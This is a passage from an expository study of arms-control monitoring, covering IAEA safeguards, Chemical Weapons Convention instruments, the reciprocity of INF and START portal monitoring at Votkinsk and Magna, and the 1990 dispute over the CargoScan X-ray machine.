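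The panels mattered because the uranium balance is reliable only if nothing enters or leaves by another route. If the operator connected a second supply of 1,000 kilograms of undeclared natural uranium behind the panels, the plant could turn it into another 111 kilograms of 4 per cent product, and the declared accounts would still balance. To rule this out, inspectors needed to follow the pipes and valves around the cascades, but they did not need to know how the rotors worked.

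IAEA inspectors visited Resende in October 2004, and in November Brazil announced that the agency had accepted its approach in principle. Officials and the press reported that the centrifuges remained covered but that inspectors got a better view of the surrounding pipes, valves and connections. Brazil formally opened the plant in 2006. The IAEA must keep the details of the settlement confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how complete the inspectors' view is.

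Some uncertainty remained because inspectors who cannot see the machines find it harder to count them and to estimate how much uranium the plant could process. A state with undeclared uranium feed could use spare capacity to enrich it secretly. Under an approach dating from 1983, inspectors at centrifuge plants in several other countries can enter the cascade halls at short notice and see the outside of the machines but not the inside, whereas Brazil treated the casings as secret too.

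The IAEA anticipated a milder version of this problem in its 1972 model safeguards agreement, which lets a host state request a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors then measure what crosses the boundary of that area, much as American inspectors at Votkinsk checked what crossed the factory fence. This arrangement works only if the inspectors can establish that nothing crosses the boundary without their knowledge.

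### On-site instruments in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Toxic chemicals are as easy to divide as uranium, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has different rules for where monitoring equipment is installed. It provides for "monitoring with on-site instruments" at plants that destroy chemical weapons, at former weapons factories, and at the few facilities allowed to make small amounts of the most dangerous agents for purposes such as research and protection. These agents, listed in the Convention's Schedule 1, include sarin and sulphur mustard.

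Inspectors visit commercial plants that handle the less tightly controlled chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3, but do not install permanent instruments there. A normal inspection lasts at most 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 hours at a Schedule 3 plant. Nuclear safeguards do put permanent instruments in commercial plants, but the negotiators kept them out of the ordinary chemical industry, where companies have the most trade secrets to lose. Without them, inspectors have no continuous record of what a chemical plant makes between visits, and many plants can switch products.

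Where the Convention does provide for instruments, a facility agreement serves much the same purpose as the nuclear facility attachment. The host has to prepare the site and support the installation. It may examine any instrument the inspectors install and have it tested in the presence of its own staff. The inspectors may use the host's process instruments after examining and testing them.

The Convention also requires the host to notify the inspecting body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), of any event that may affect the monitoring system. If the system registers something unusual, the OPCW must find out whether the cause is a fault or activity at the site, which gives the host some protection against an accusation based only on a broken sensor. The OPCW can send inspectors at once if necessary.

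In practice, instruments at destruction plants have mostly supplemented resident inspectors. They stayed while the plants were running and followed the work partly through the operators' cameras and control-room displays, because it was unsafe to stand beside a leaking shell or a furnace. This use of instruments largely ended in July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles. At Schedule 1 facilities, the OPCW has relied mainly on visits.

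Syria is a rare case of the OPCW monitoring sites remotely with its own equipment. After Syria joined the Convention in 2013, the plan for its former weapons factories included sealing several underground structures. The OPCW fitted some of them with monitoring equipment to detect attempts to reopen them. By then the tunnels contained no working production lines that the equipment could reveal.

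## Reciprocity between the two sides

Nobody suggested that Syria should monitor tunnels in other countries in return for the sensors in its own. But rivals that negotiate as equals usually want something in return, and they can judge it by two standards.

Formal reciprocity means that the treaty gives both sides the same rights or the same number of monitored sites. Functional reciprocity means that both sides gain comparable assurance and bear comparable exposure, even if their equipment differs. Assurance is the inspecting side's confidence that the other is complying. Exposure is what a host reveals to the inspectors, along with the cost and inconvenience of hosting them.

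An arrangement can give two states identical monitoring rights without benefiting them equally. Suppose two rivals may each monitor one of the other's missile plants. The first state builds 40 mobile missiles a year at its plant, while the second has stopped production at its own. The second state's inspectors count 40 missiles a year, and the first state's inspectors count none. Negotiators could compensate the first state by letting it inspect the second's submarine bases too, but then the rights would no longer match.

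For both sides to have equal assurance, a government that publishes little about its forces may have to open more sites than a less secretive rival, so that each knows as much about the other.

### Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty gave each side one plant to monitor, but on different grounds. Article XI (text published by the Reagan Library, 1987) let each side monitor a plant where the other assembled a ground-launched missile with a stage that looked like a stage of a banned solid-fuel missile. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk qualified because it assembled the SS-25. A party with no such plant had to open an "agreed former missile production facility" instead, so the United States opened Magna.

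Accounts differ on who chose the Magna plant. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* says the United States designated it for reciprocity, whereas the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* says the Soviet Union chose it. Both may be partly right, since the treaty required agreement. The plant had stopped making Pershing II motors in June 1987, six months before the treaty was signed.

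Nearly every right at Votkinsk had a counterpart at Magna, so a practical decision at either site affected the other. Both teams could have the same number of inspectors and the same number of direct telephone lines to their embassies, and each host built a warehouse for the other side. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* lists equal treatment of the two teams among the main topics of the first weeks. The Soviet inspectors moved into new apartments in Utah, with a swimming pool and a tennis court, about two weeks after the Americans moved into theirs at Votkinsk.

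The monitoring itself was less alike:

| | Americans at Votkinsk | Soviet inspectors at Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the site | The plant still assembled the SS-25 | The plant had made Pershing II motors |
| Vehicles the host had to open from 1989 | Those at least 14.00 m long, or with a cargo section of that length | Those able to hold a cargo 3.25 m long and 1.02 m in diameter |
| Imaging equipment | X-ray machine | None |
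| Direct view of missiles or stages | Eight canister openings a year | Every missile or stage above the size threshold |
| Lighting at the gate | Supplied by the Americans | Supplied by the Americans |

The two sides could depart from strict equality when it suited them. As the last row shows, the United States supplied the lights at both sites, as inspector at one and host at the other.

The 1989 *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* ruled out imaging equipment at Magna and gave the Soviet inspectors direct access to the stages instead. Either side could end this arrangement, but direct access would then have continued for at least nine months while the two sides agreed on how to use an imaging machine and the Americans put up a building for it.

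The Soviet side almost certainly never took the option of using an imaging machine. A history by the Federation of American Scientists lists traffic lights, gate switches and closed-circuit television among the equipment at Magna, and the inspectors measured cargo with a tape and a fixed rod. Neither that history nor *Work done*, a local Deseret News report on the inspectors' departure in 2001, mentions an imaging machine. The Soviet inspectors had little need for one because they could look at a rocket motor directly, whereas the Americans used X-rays because the missile was inside a canister.

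The two plants were exposed to a fairly similar degree, though Magna was more exposed in one respect. The American inspectors saw inside eight canisters a year, while the Soviet inspectors saw every large motor that left Magna, including types that the treaty did not restrict. In the first year, the length threshold at Magna was 3.68 metres, the length of the Pershing II's first stage. The United States then agreed to lower it, which opened more of the plant's cargo to inspection.

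The assurance each side gained was much less equal. The Americans learned that a working assembly line, with staff who had built the SS-20, was not sending out more of them disguised as a similar missile. The Soviets learned that a plant that had stopped making Pershing motors had not resumed, but the United States was unlikely to cheat at the one plant with Soviet inspectors at the gate. Some Americans thought the imbalance favored the Soviet Union. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Union would send trained intelligence agents, while the United States would send hired technicians.

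### Rights that end together

Article XI also linked the two sides' rights to monitor. From the end of the treaty's second year, if neither party assembled a missile like the SS-25 for 12 consecutive months, both would lose the right to monitor until one of them resumed assembly.

The United States did not assemble such missiles, so both sides' monitoring rights depended on Votkinsk. If the plant had stopped assembling them in March 1992, the Americans would have lost their right to monitor it in March 1993. The Soviet Union's successors would have had to leave Magna, Utah, at the same time, even though nothing had changed there. The clause ensured that neither side would host inspectors while having none of its own at the other's site.

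It never took effect, and monitoring ran for the full 13 years, ending at both plants on 31 May 2001, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that ran the American side. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* reports that in December 2000 the parties signed an agreement on closing the sites.

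START I let each side monitor the plants where the other assembled mobile intercontinental missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this rule covered two Soviet plants, at Votkinsk and at Pavlograd in Ukraine, and one American plant, at Promontory, Utah, which assembled a stage of the Peacekeeper missile. Formal reciprocity can mean applying the same rule to both sides or monitoring the same number of sites on each, and START I did only the first.

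The rule arose because US negotiators doubted they could find and count Soviet missiles that moved by road and rail, as the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* explains. They first proposed a ban on mobile missiles, then settled for limits, backed by data exchanges and monitoring at the factory. The United States dropped its own plans for mobile missiles but agreed to apply the same restrictions to the Peacekeeper, which stood in fixed silos. Promontory thus served much the same purpose as Magna, since the United States offered it so that the rule would apply to both sides.

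American monitoring under START I began at both plants in January 1995. It ended at Pavlograd that May, by agreement with Ukraine. Russia never set up a team at Promontory, possibly because of the cost and because missiles in silos are easy to count from space. Its right to monitor the plant lapsed on 27 April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped producing the Peacekeeper.

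Five weeks later the INF inspections ended too. The Russians left Magna, but the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* notes that an American team stayed at Votkinsk under START I. For the next eight and a half years, the United States monitored a Russian missile plant without Russia monitoring an American one. The rules allowed this because each country's right to monitor lasted only while the other made the relevant missile, and only Russia still did.

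### The end of monitoring at Votkinsk in 2009

START I was due to expire on 5 December 2009, and Russia and the United States were negotiating a successor. Russia wanted the monitoring at Votkinsk to end with the old treaty. *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, cites a source close to the talks who said that Russian inspectors had not monitored similar American plants since 2001. The source added that both sides could carry out plenty of other measures.

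This was an appeal to formal reciprocity, and the plant's importance gave it some force. Votkinsk produced all of Russia's intercontinental missiles, including the new Topol-M and RS-24. American monitors at its gate could follow the pace of Russia's modernisation, and Russia had nothing comparable in return.

The American argument was that the team at Votkinsk made up for a difference between the two forces. According to a commentary for Brookings, a Washington research institute, mobile missiles are hard to target, which is good for nuclear stability, but also hard to count, which is bad for arms control. The inspectors at Votkinsk had given the United States a good count. The United States had no mobile intercontinental missiles of its own, and Russia could count American silos and submarines by other means.

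Both arguments were coherent, but the American position had changed within a year. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the Bush administration's November 2008 proposal to Moscow did not include monitoring at Votkinsk. Paula DeSutter, the official responsible for verification at the time, said the administration did not plan to limit delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers) and so did not need to count every missile Russia built. Congressional officials said the Obama administration had told them that it "got stuck" with a deal to close the site. DeSutter replied that the proposal had never been a negotiated agreement.

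Russia was therefore rejecting something the previous American administration had already been ready to give up. DeSutter's explanation also shows that a monitor's value depends on what the treaty limits. A count of new mobile missiles matters a good deal when there is a limit on missiles, as the Obama administration was seeking, and much less when there isn't.

The closure was orderly. In October 2009 the two sides signed procedures for it, which appear in a diplomatic cable published as Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009). The monitors had to hand over a last monthly report, remove their equipment or transfer it to Russia, and return the buildings that Russia had built for them, including their headquarters and living quarters. The Americans left on 4 December, more than 21 years after Colonel Englund's team had arrived. Russia had declined to renew its consent, as it was entitled to do, but had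 not withdrawn it while a treaty was still in force.

### New START and its expiry

New START, signed in April 2010, had no monitoring at factory gates. Instead, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*, each side had to notify the other within 48 hours when a missile or other item limited by the treaty left a production plant. Each could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at sites with deployed weapons.

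These rules applied equally to both sides, but a host's notification is weaker evidence than an inspector seeing the missile at the gate. Suppose a plant ships 30 missiles and declares 28. Inspectors at the gate would have a good chance of noticing the other two. Under New START, the inspecting side would need to spot them by satellite or, during a visit, find a missile whose identification number was missing from the declared list.

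American critics objected to the change. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* quotes John Bolton, a former senior US arms control official, complaining that the United States had lost important rights, including production monitoring. The United States did lose those rights, but that does not mean the treaty could not be verified. To benefit from two hidden missiles, Russia would also have had to hide their launchers, crews and bases for years.

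Equal rights did not prevent a new dispute over reciprocity. Visits had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, saying that American travel restrictions in effect kept Russian inspectors out and gave the United States "unilateral advantages". Each side was still entitled to 18 inspections a year. Russia was now objecting that it could not use its rights in practice, whereas in 2009 it had objected to the formal terms.

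The United States found Russia in violation of the treaty in January 2023, and the following month President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. In June the United States responded in kind by withholding its own data and notifications and suspending inspections. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main numerical limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same, but his offer would not have brought inspectors back.

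The INF Treaty ended in 2019, and New START expired on 5 February 2026, at the end of the only extension it allowed. That left the United States and Russia with no treaty limiting the size of their nuclear forces and no right to inspect each other's missile plants.

### Stations for detecting nuclear tests

Governments have argued about who should host seismic stations much as they argued about factories, although the stations are not strictly installed equipment.

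In 1962 American and Soviet scientists discussed sealed, unmanned stations, soon known as "black boxes", that would help enforce a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy that December, offering to host three and to accept two or three inspections a year. The Soviet proposal expected the other nuclear powers to do likewise, so the dispute was over numbers rather than formal reciprocity. The Americans wanted more stations, and in early 1963 they were still asking for seven inspections a year. Equal numbers would have given the Americans less assurance than the Soviets, because the Soviet Union was more than twice the size of the United States and far more closed to foreigners. The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed in August 1963 avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal, and it provided for no stations.

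The three governments tried again from 1977 to 1980, this time to ban underground tests too. They discussed putting ten tamper-indicating stations in the Soviet Union and ten in the United States. The Soviet side then asked Britain to host ten as well. Britain offered one, in Scotland. Most of the ten would have had to go to overseas territories because Britain itself was far too small for them. Britain also carried out its nuclear tests at the American site in Nevada, so stations at home would have added almost nothing.

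If the number of stations depended on what monitoring required, Britain needed only one. The Soviet Union could reply that Britain was negotiating as a nuclear power with the same standing as the other two and should carry the same burden. It may also have hoped to delay the talks or divide the allies. The negotiators adjourned in November 1980 without a treaty. The dispute over the British stations was one of several obstacles, along with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and fading American support for a complete ban.

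In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental organisation, achieved what the governments had not by agreeing with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. By July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. The agreement gave each country the same number of stations, but the Soviet side gave up more secrecy because civilian scientists had long recorded the Nevada tests from nearby.

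The Soviet government, which had stopped testing in 1985, accepted the American instruments to show that verification was no excuse for the United States to continue. But when Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The project showed that a closed state could host foreign instruments near a secret site, but not that it would let them record the events a treaty would restrict.

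In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because of doubts about measuring the size of Soviet explosions. American officials favoured a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed of the crushing indicates the explosion's power. Soviet officials preferred seismic measurements from a distance. On 17 August Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American specialists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The two sides tried both methods, and a 1990 protocol allowed both.

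Reciprocity was fairly easy to arrange in this case because each side had a large test site and exploded bombs of similar size, so equal rights gave them roughly equal information. Votkinsk and Magna did not match in this way, and neither did Britain and the Soviet Union.

### Regimes that are unequal by design

Nuclear safeguards are not even formally reciprocal between the nuclear powers and other states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its non-nuclear-weapon members to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, but it does not require the United States, Russia, Britain, France or China to accept any.

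During the negotiations, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan objected that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and might reveal commercial secrets, while their American competitors would face neither problem. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson responded by offering to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer, and the other three nuclear powers eventually followed.

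Under these voluntary offers, the host lists the facilities it is willing to open and can remove any of them later. The agency chooses which of the listed facilities to inspect. In practice it selects only a few, because its money does more good in states that have promised not to build weapons. A country with a legal arsenal is already known to have nuclear weapons, so finding that it had diverted a few kilograms of plutonium from a power station would reveal little.

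Voluntary offers therefore make the two sides' exposure to inspection somewhat more equal but do little to equalize the assurance they receive. A German company could take comfort that its American rival might have to accept the same cameras, but the German government learned nothing from this about American warheads.

Most states accepted the bargain all the same. They gained easier access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise, still unfulfilled, that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. They also gained a different kind of reciprocity, with their neighbours. Japan cannot inspect American weapons plants, but Japan and South Korea each benefit from the agency's cameras in the other country. India has long called the treaty discriminatory and has never signed it.

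In 1991, the Security Council imposed monitoring on Iraq without a reciprocal arrangement and made relief from sanctions depend on Iraq's compliance. Iraq did not accept the long-term monitoring plan until November 1993, two years after the Council adopted it, and stopped cooperating in 1998.

### Whether acceptance depends on symmetry

States sometimes accept monitoring equipment that their rivals do not have to accept, though negotiators often assume otherwise. Dozens of states host IAEA equipment with no right to install any in the nuclear powers. Nor does reciprocity guarantee acceptance. The nuclear powers could have had matching black boxes in 1963, and equal inspection rights did not save New START.

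The evidence suggests that symmetry matters most between rivals who are free to refuse monitoring and who get no other reward for hosting it. Russia tolerated one-sided monitoring from 2001 to 2009, while a treaty required it, but objected when negotiating a new one. An imbalance may therefore cause little trouble for years and still make the arrangement harder to renew.

A matching site can be worth having even if its inspectors learn almost nothing. While both teams were in place, the Soviet Union knew that if it cut off the power to the American instruments at Votkinsk, the United States could do the same at Magna. Each host had people and equipment at the other's site, which gave it a reason not to interfere. The United States lost this protection at Votkinsk after 2001. A matching site also makes a treaty easier to defend at home, because legislators can understand "one plant each" more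 easily than an argument about the difficulty of counting mobile missiles.

It is hard to tell whether a demand for symmetry is sincere. A host that wants to keep inspectors out for other reasons can ask for a reciprocal arrangement that it knows its rival cannot or will not provide, as the Soviet Union may have done with Britain. The inspecting side can test the demand by offering what the host asked for and seeing whether the host accepts.

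In 2009 the United States could not have offered an exact match because it no longer built land-based intercontinental missiles. But it was still buying new Trident missiles for its submarines, and it could have proposed a Russian team at the gate of a plant that made them. Russia would have gained little from counting the missiles, since the number of launch tubes on American submarines already limited how many Tridents could be deployed. The offer would still have shown whether Moscow objected to the imbalance or to the monitors themselves.

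## What an image may show: the 1990 X-ray dispute at Votkinsk

For most of March 1990, the Soviet Union refused to let American inspectors use an X-ray machine at the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant. Soviet negotiators had proposed imaging during the INF talks, and Soviet engineers had laid the machine's foundations. Ten weeks before the standoff began, a Soviet ambassador had signed a document specifying the machine in detail, including the width of its beam. The two governments agreed that the Americans could have an image, but disagreed about how much it could show and who decided when the machine was ready.

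### What CargoScan measured

The machine, called CargoScan, measured the missile's second stage to establish whether a canister held a permitted SS-25 or a banned SS-20. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed in December 1989, describes how it worked. A particle accelerator beside the track produced X-rays with energies of up to nine million electronvolts, enough to pass through the railcar, the canister and the missile. A shutter and a narrow slit shaped the X-rays into a vertical fan about a centimetre thick. As a cable pulled the railcar through the fan, detectors on the far side recorded the image one column at a time. Each column covered 7.2 millimetres, so the permitted image was about 470 columns long.

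The image was allowed to show only two strips of the stage, one along the top of the missile and one along the bottom. It had to leave out everything within 69.5 centimetres of the centre line, a band 1.39 metres high. This band hid the hollow channel that runs along the axis of a solid-fuel motor. The shape of the channel governs how fast the fuel burns.

The inspectors could still measure the stage from the strips. The ends of the motor casing were curved, and the image had to show the four points where these curves crossed the edges of the excluded band, two at the front and two at the rear. The distance between the front and rear points gave the stage's length, and the outer edges of the casing gave its diameter. The Soviet side also had to allow an extra 25 centimetres at one end of the image and 7 at the other, because the missile might not sit exactly where the inspectors expected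 and the picture might be poor at its edges.

Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993) is the official American history of the inspections, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has put much of it online. According to this history, the US government had always regarded CargoScan as critical. The eight canister openings a year were too few to replace it. A single SS-20 found after the mid-1991 elimination deadline would violate the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times (1989) pointed out.

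### A machine more than a year late

In *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right* (2022), Scott Ritter, a former Marine intelligence officer who served on the American team, traces the trouble to hasty negotiations. He writes that American officials had devised portal monitoring earlier in the talks, when the Soviet Union still wanted to keep some SS-20s. Moscow found the idea so intrusive that it preferred to give up all the missiles. In November 1987, weeks before the signing, Soviet negotiators disclosed that the SS-25 and the SS-20 had nearly identical first stages. The two sides then revived portal monitoring, which nobody had expected to use, and left the details for later.

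Ritter says CargoScan was supposed to be working by the end of 1988, but engineers were still testing it in the United States in the summer of 1989. The Americans also lacked the detailed drawings that might have reassured the Soviets that the machine would collect only what the treaty allowed.

Soviet engineers meanwhile laid the foundation, built a rail spur and put up a shielding wall. According to the FAS text, several steps remained in June 1989 before scanning could start. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, the buildings had to be finished, and the Americans had to ship and test the equipment. Finally, Soviet officials had to approve the equipment and its operating procedures.

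By mid-November 1989 the system's modules were in place, and Soviet officials said the final installation could go ahead. The two governments signed the Memorandum on 21 December. Technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990, and the American experts declared the machine ready after testing it.

Until then, the Americans had watched missiles leave the plant for about twenty months without X-raying any of them, mainly because their own machine was late. That gap makes it harder to argue that a few more weeks' delay endangered American security, but it also added to the political pressure to start imaging. Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty were citing the missing machine as proof that nobody could verify Soviet compliance.

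### The railcar in the inspection building

In late February Soviet officials raised several objections to how CargoScan would operate. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each one, arguing that the treaty and the new Memorandum already authorised both the machine and the procedures for using it, but the Soviet officials disagreed.

On 1 March the plant declared that a railcar carrying a missile was about to leave. The inspectors measured the canister as usual, and Peterson asked for a scan. The Soviet side would not move the car to the X-ray track. The two sides agreed to move it instead to the heated inspection building inside the American compound, where the inspectors watched it constantly while the two governments conferred.

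This arrangement suited both sides for a few days, because the Americans could be sure that nobody had swapped the missile and the Soviet side had not given up its objection. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the guards put their rifles on the floor while the two teams threw a foam football around. He rejects a claim in the American press that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the inspectors. But the Soviet Defence Ministry was fining the factory for late deliveries. Soviet staff told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would contribute.

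On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that the railcar would leave at once and that others would follow, all without imaging. Peterson declared that the officials were denying the United States its treaty rights, and had photographs taken. He also asked for the canister to be opened under the clause allowing eight such inspections a year, and the Soviet side agreed. Lifflander and his colleagues shone torches along the missile and saw three stages, as expected of an SS-25. The railcar then left. Two more left later the same day after a manual inspection, over American objections.

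Press accounts from the time give different dates. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* placed the departures on Saturday 10 March and said that the Memorandum was more than a year old. Harahan's dates are more reliable, because he drew on a record of events that Peterson wrote on 10 March, and the Memorandum is dated December 1989.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days going through the machine and its procedures with the site staff. By the end of March, CargoScan was in use.

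### The Soviet objections

According to the FAS text, the February objections concerned magnetic tape storage, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Soviets mainly wanted to prevent the machine from photographing more of the missile than was needed to establish its dimensions. Lifflander adds that they worried about how the X-rays might affect the solid fuel. The Memorandum already covered all these matters, but incompletely.

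- **The area of the image.** The host could shield the parts of the missile that the Americans were not allowed to see. It also attached radiation detectors to the outside of the car, inside and outside the permitted zone. Both sides read these after each scan. If the beam had strayed, the inspectors had to erase the image while the Soviet side watched, and scan again. But the two governments had not chosen the type of detector. They had given themselves three months after installation to test two candidates, and could use both if they failed to agree.

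- **Tape storage.** The detectors showed where the radiation had fallen, but not what the computer had kept. The Americans' approved equipment included tape drives, and the Memorandum let them store images permanently at the portal. If an excessive image had already been copied to tape, erasing it from the machine's memory would achieve nothing. Harahan does not explain the Soviet objection to tapes, but this was probably part of it.

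- **Operating procedures.** If an image was too poor to show whether the missile was an SS-20, the inspectors could check the machine and repeat the scan. They were to judge whether it was working properly by "objective criteria" that the two sides would establish when it was installed. Without agreed criteria, a host could suspect that the inspectors would keep calling images poor in order to take more of them.

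- **Radiation safety.** The Memorandum's limits suggest that the fuel was in little danger. One metre from the source, the machine could deliver at most 670 rads a minute on a 50-hertz power supply. The railcar had to be at least three metres away, where the rate would be a ninth of that, or about 74 rads a minute. A beam 1.6 centimetres wide would pass over any point on a car moving at 15 centimetres per second in about a tenth of a second. The nearest wall would therefore receive about 0.13 rads, roughly a tenth of the dose from a typical medical CT scan. Manufacturers routinely X-ray solid-fuel motors themselves to look for cracks. However, a car that stalled with the beam on would receive more than a rad every second, so the plant had reason to want the safety controls explained in writing.

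Peterson was correct that the Memorandum gave the United States a right to image the missiles. The Memorandum required the inspectors to give the host their operating manuals and discuss them before using the machine, but it did not require the host to approve them. If it had, Moscow could have blocked the imaging indefinitely by withholding approval.

The text also gave the Soviet position some support. The two sides still had to decide some details jointly after installation. Another clause required them to stop using a device if it "is established" that the device could perform functions unconnected with the treaty, but did not specify who would establish this. The Memorandum also did not specify who would declare the machine ready. It had a rule for a broken machine but no rule for resolving a disagreement over whether the machine was ready.

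The Americans had protected themselves against similar problems at Magna. Before the Soviet Union could install an imaging machine there, it had to describe how the design would prevent the machine from imaging excluded parts of a missile, how the machine stored and displayed data, and how its safety controls and shielding worked. The two sides also had to agree on how the machine would be used. These conditions addressed many of the same issues as the Soviet objections at Votkinsk. The overlap shows that the United States would have regarded such questions as reasonable if it had been the host, though it does not prove that the Soviet objections were sincere.

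The Soviet side objected to CargoScan, not to monitoring equipment in general. By mid-1989 the Americans had 28 television cameras at Votkinsk, but CargoScan was the only instrument there that could image the inside of a missile through its casing.

### Why the two sides settled

The right to open a canister helped to contain the dispute. When the first railcar left, the Americans knew that it carried an SS-25, which was the information they had wanted from the image. They were less sure about the other two cars, which they had inspected only manually. They could not have relied on opening canisters for long, because opening every one would have used up the year's allowance after eight missiles.

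The plant would open a canister but refused an X-ray of two narrow strips. A person looking into an open canister with a torch can see the outside of the missile, including parts that the X-ray image left out, but cannot see inside the motor. An X-ray can reveal the thickness of the motor's casing and the arrangement of its fuel. The Soviet choice is consistent with a real concern about the inside of the motor, but it is also what one would expect from a host that was only stalling, since there was a limit on openings but not on scans.

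Both governments also kept the argument narrow. Lifflander recalls that the Americans declared the incident an "ambiguity" and not a violation, so Moscow could change its position without admitting guilt. The episode was still covered in a February 1991 American report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance, which Harahan cites.

Baker's letter made the dispute urgent, and people who knew the machine worked out the solution. George Look, who represented the Secretary of Defense in the treaty's joint commission, led the American delegation from Washington. Lev Kokurin of the Soviet defence industry led the Soviet side. Peterson, the American director of portal monitoring, also took part, as did Anatoly Tomilov, the Soviet official in charge of carrying out the treaty at the factory. If someone raised an objection about tapes or shielding, they could examine it beside the equipment.

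Harahan reports that the experts agreed on "technical and operational steps" that met the Soviet concerns without reducing CargoScan's ability to operate as the Memorandum allowed, but he does not say what the steps were. Lifflander says only that the officials resolved the remaining differences. Ritter credits an American lieutenant, John Sartorius, with the decisive compromise but does not describe it in his article. Joint control of the tapes and a written sequence for each scan would have answered two of the objections, but it is a guess that the steps included them. The claim that the steps did not reduce CargoScan's capability comes from an American official history, and outsiders cannot check it without knowing the terms.

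Both countries had political reasons to settle the dispute, as they were negotiating START I and a treaty on conventional forces and hoped to sign both that year. The week before, the press had revealed that East Germany secretly held 24 SS-23 missiles, a type banned by the INF Treaty. The Los Angeles Times took Baker's intervention as a sign that the administration feared critics would use the two incidents against the new agreements.

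Podvig and Woolf (2019) found a similar pattern in other disputes. In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, they argue that technical solutions can make a settlement politically possible, but work best when both parties want to avoid a political quarrel. One of their cases is Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, which the United States considered a violation of the same INF Treaty. As relations worsened after 2013, the two governments failed to agree on a technical solution, and the treaty collapsed. Expert talks at Votkinsk were therefore probably necessary to settle the CargoScan dispute, but might have failed in a worse political climate.

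### Sufficient and excessive images

The argument over CargoScan involved two separate limits. An image is sufficient if it lets the inspecting side answer the treaty's question with the confidence that the parties have agreed on. It is excessive if it also reveals something that the host has not agreed to show. The same image can be both. At Votkinsk the question was whether the missile was an SS-20, and different images would have compared as follows:

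| Image | Does it answer the question? | What else might it reveal? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside of the canister | No | Almost nothing |
| Two strips, 10 cm per pixel | Doubtful, since the stages differ by only two pixels | Almost nothing |
| Two strips, 7.2 mm per pixel | Yes | The curve of the casing and a little of the outer fuel |
| Two strips, 0.5 mm per pixel | Yes | Thickness of the casing and insulation |
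| Whole stage, 7.2 mm per pixel | Yes | Shape of the central fuel channel |

An image can thus reveal too much by covering too large an area or by showing too much detail, and negotiators need a limit on each. For a possible Soviet machine at Magna, the Memorandum capped the detail the host would allow by requiring a resolution "not better than 10.0 millimeters".

A collection of images can reveal more than the limits on each image allow. If Votkinsk shipped 80 missiles of the same type in a year and the Americans kept every scan in digital form, averaging the images would reduce random noise by a factor of about nine. Because each missile would line up slightly differently with the pixels, analysts might also recover details smaller than 7.2 millimetres. Two signed paper copies of each image would be much less useful for this than a tape. A host therefore has reason to ask what the inspecting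 side will keep, even when it has no objection to any single image.

An image can also be excessive because it reveals information that inspectors do not need. If the strips showed that the SS-25's casing had become thinner, American analysts might infer that the missile had a longer range or could carry more. This would interest the Pentagon, but it would not help inspectors determine whether the missile was an SS-20.

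Two sides can agree on imaging only if some image identifies the missile without revealing design secrets. The negotiators at Votkinsk were lucky because the two missiles differed in the length of a stage, a crude feature, while the secrets lay in materials and internal shapes. If the missiles had differed only in the fuel channel, any image that distinguished them would also have revealed the secret. The inspecting side would then have needed a device that analysed the image and reported only which missile it showed, as an information barrier does.

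### Imaging after the INF Treaty

The CargoScan dispute took place while negotiators were drafting START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991. The treaty's equipment lists for monitored plants include no imaging device, though a host could choose to have a container X-rayed instead of opened.

START I limited the number of missiles and did not ban a type, so the identifier on a canister was sufficient for verification, and even a coarse image of the missile's interior would have been excessive. A U.S. Department of Defense statement describes an arrangement under which inspectors could leave containers of SS-25 first stages closed if photographs and identification numbers satisfied them about the contents. The United States kept its right to view and measure what was inside. The shift from banning a type to limiting numbers is enough to explain why START I had no machine like CargoScan,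 though the difficulties with CargoScan may also have discouraged negotiators from seeking another.

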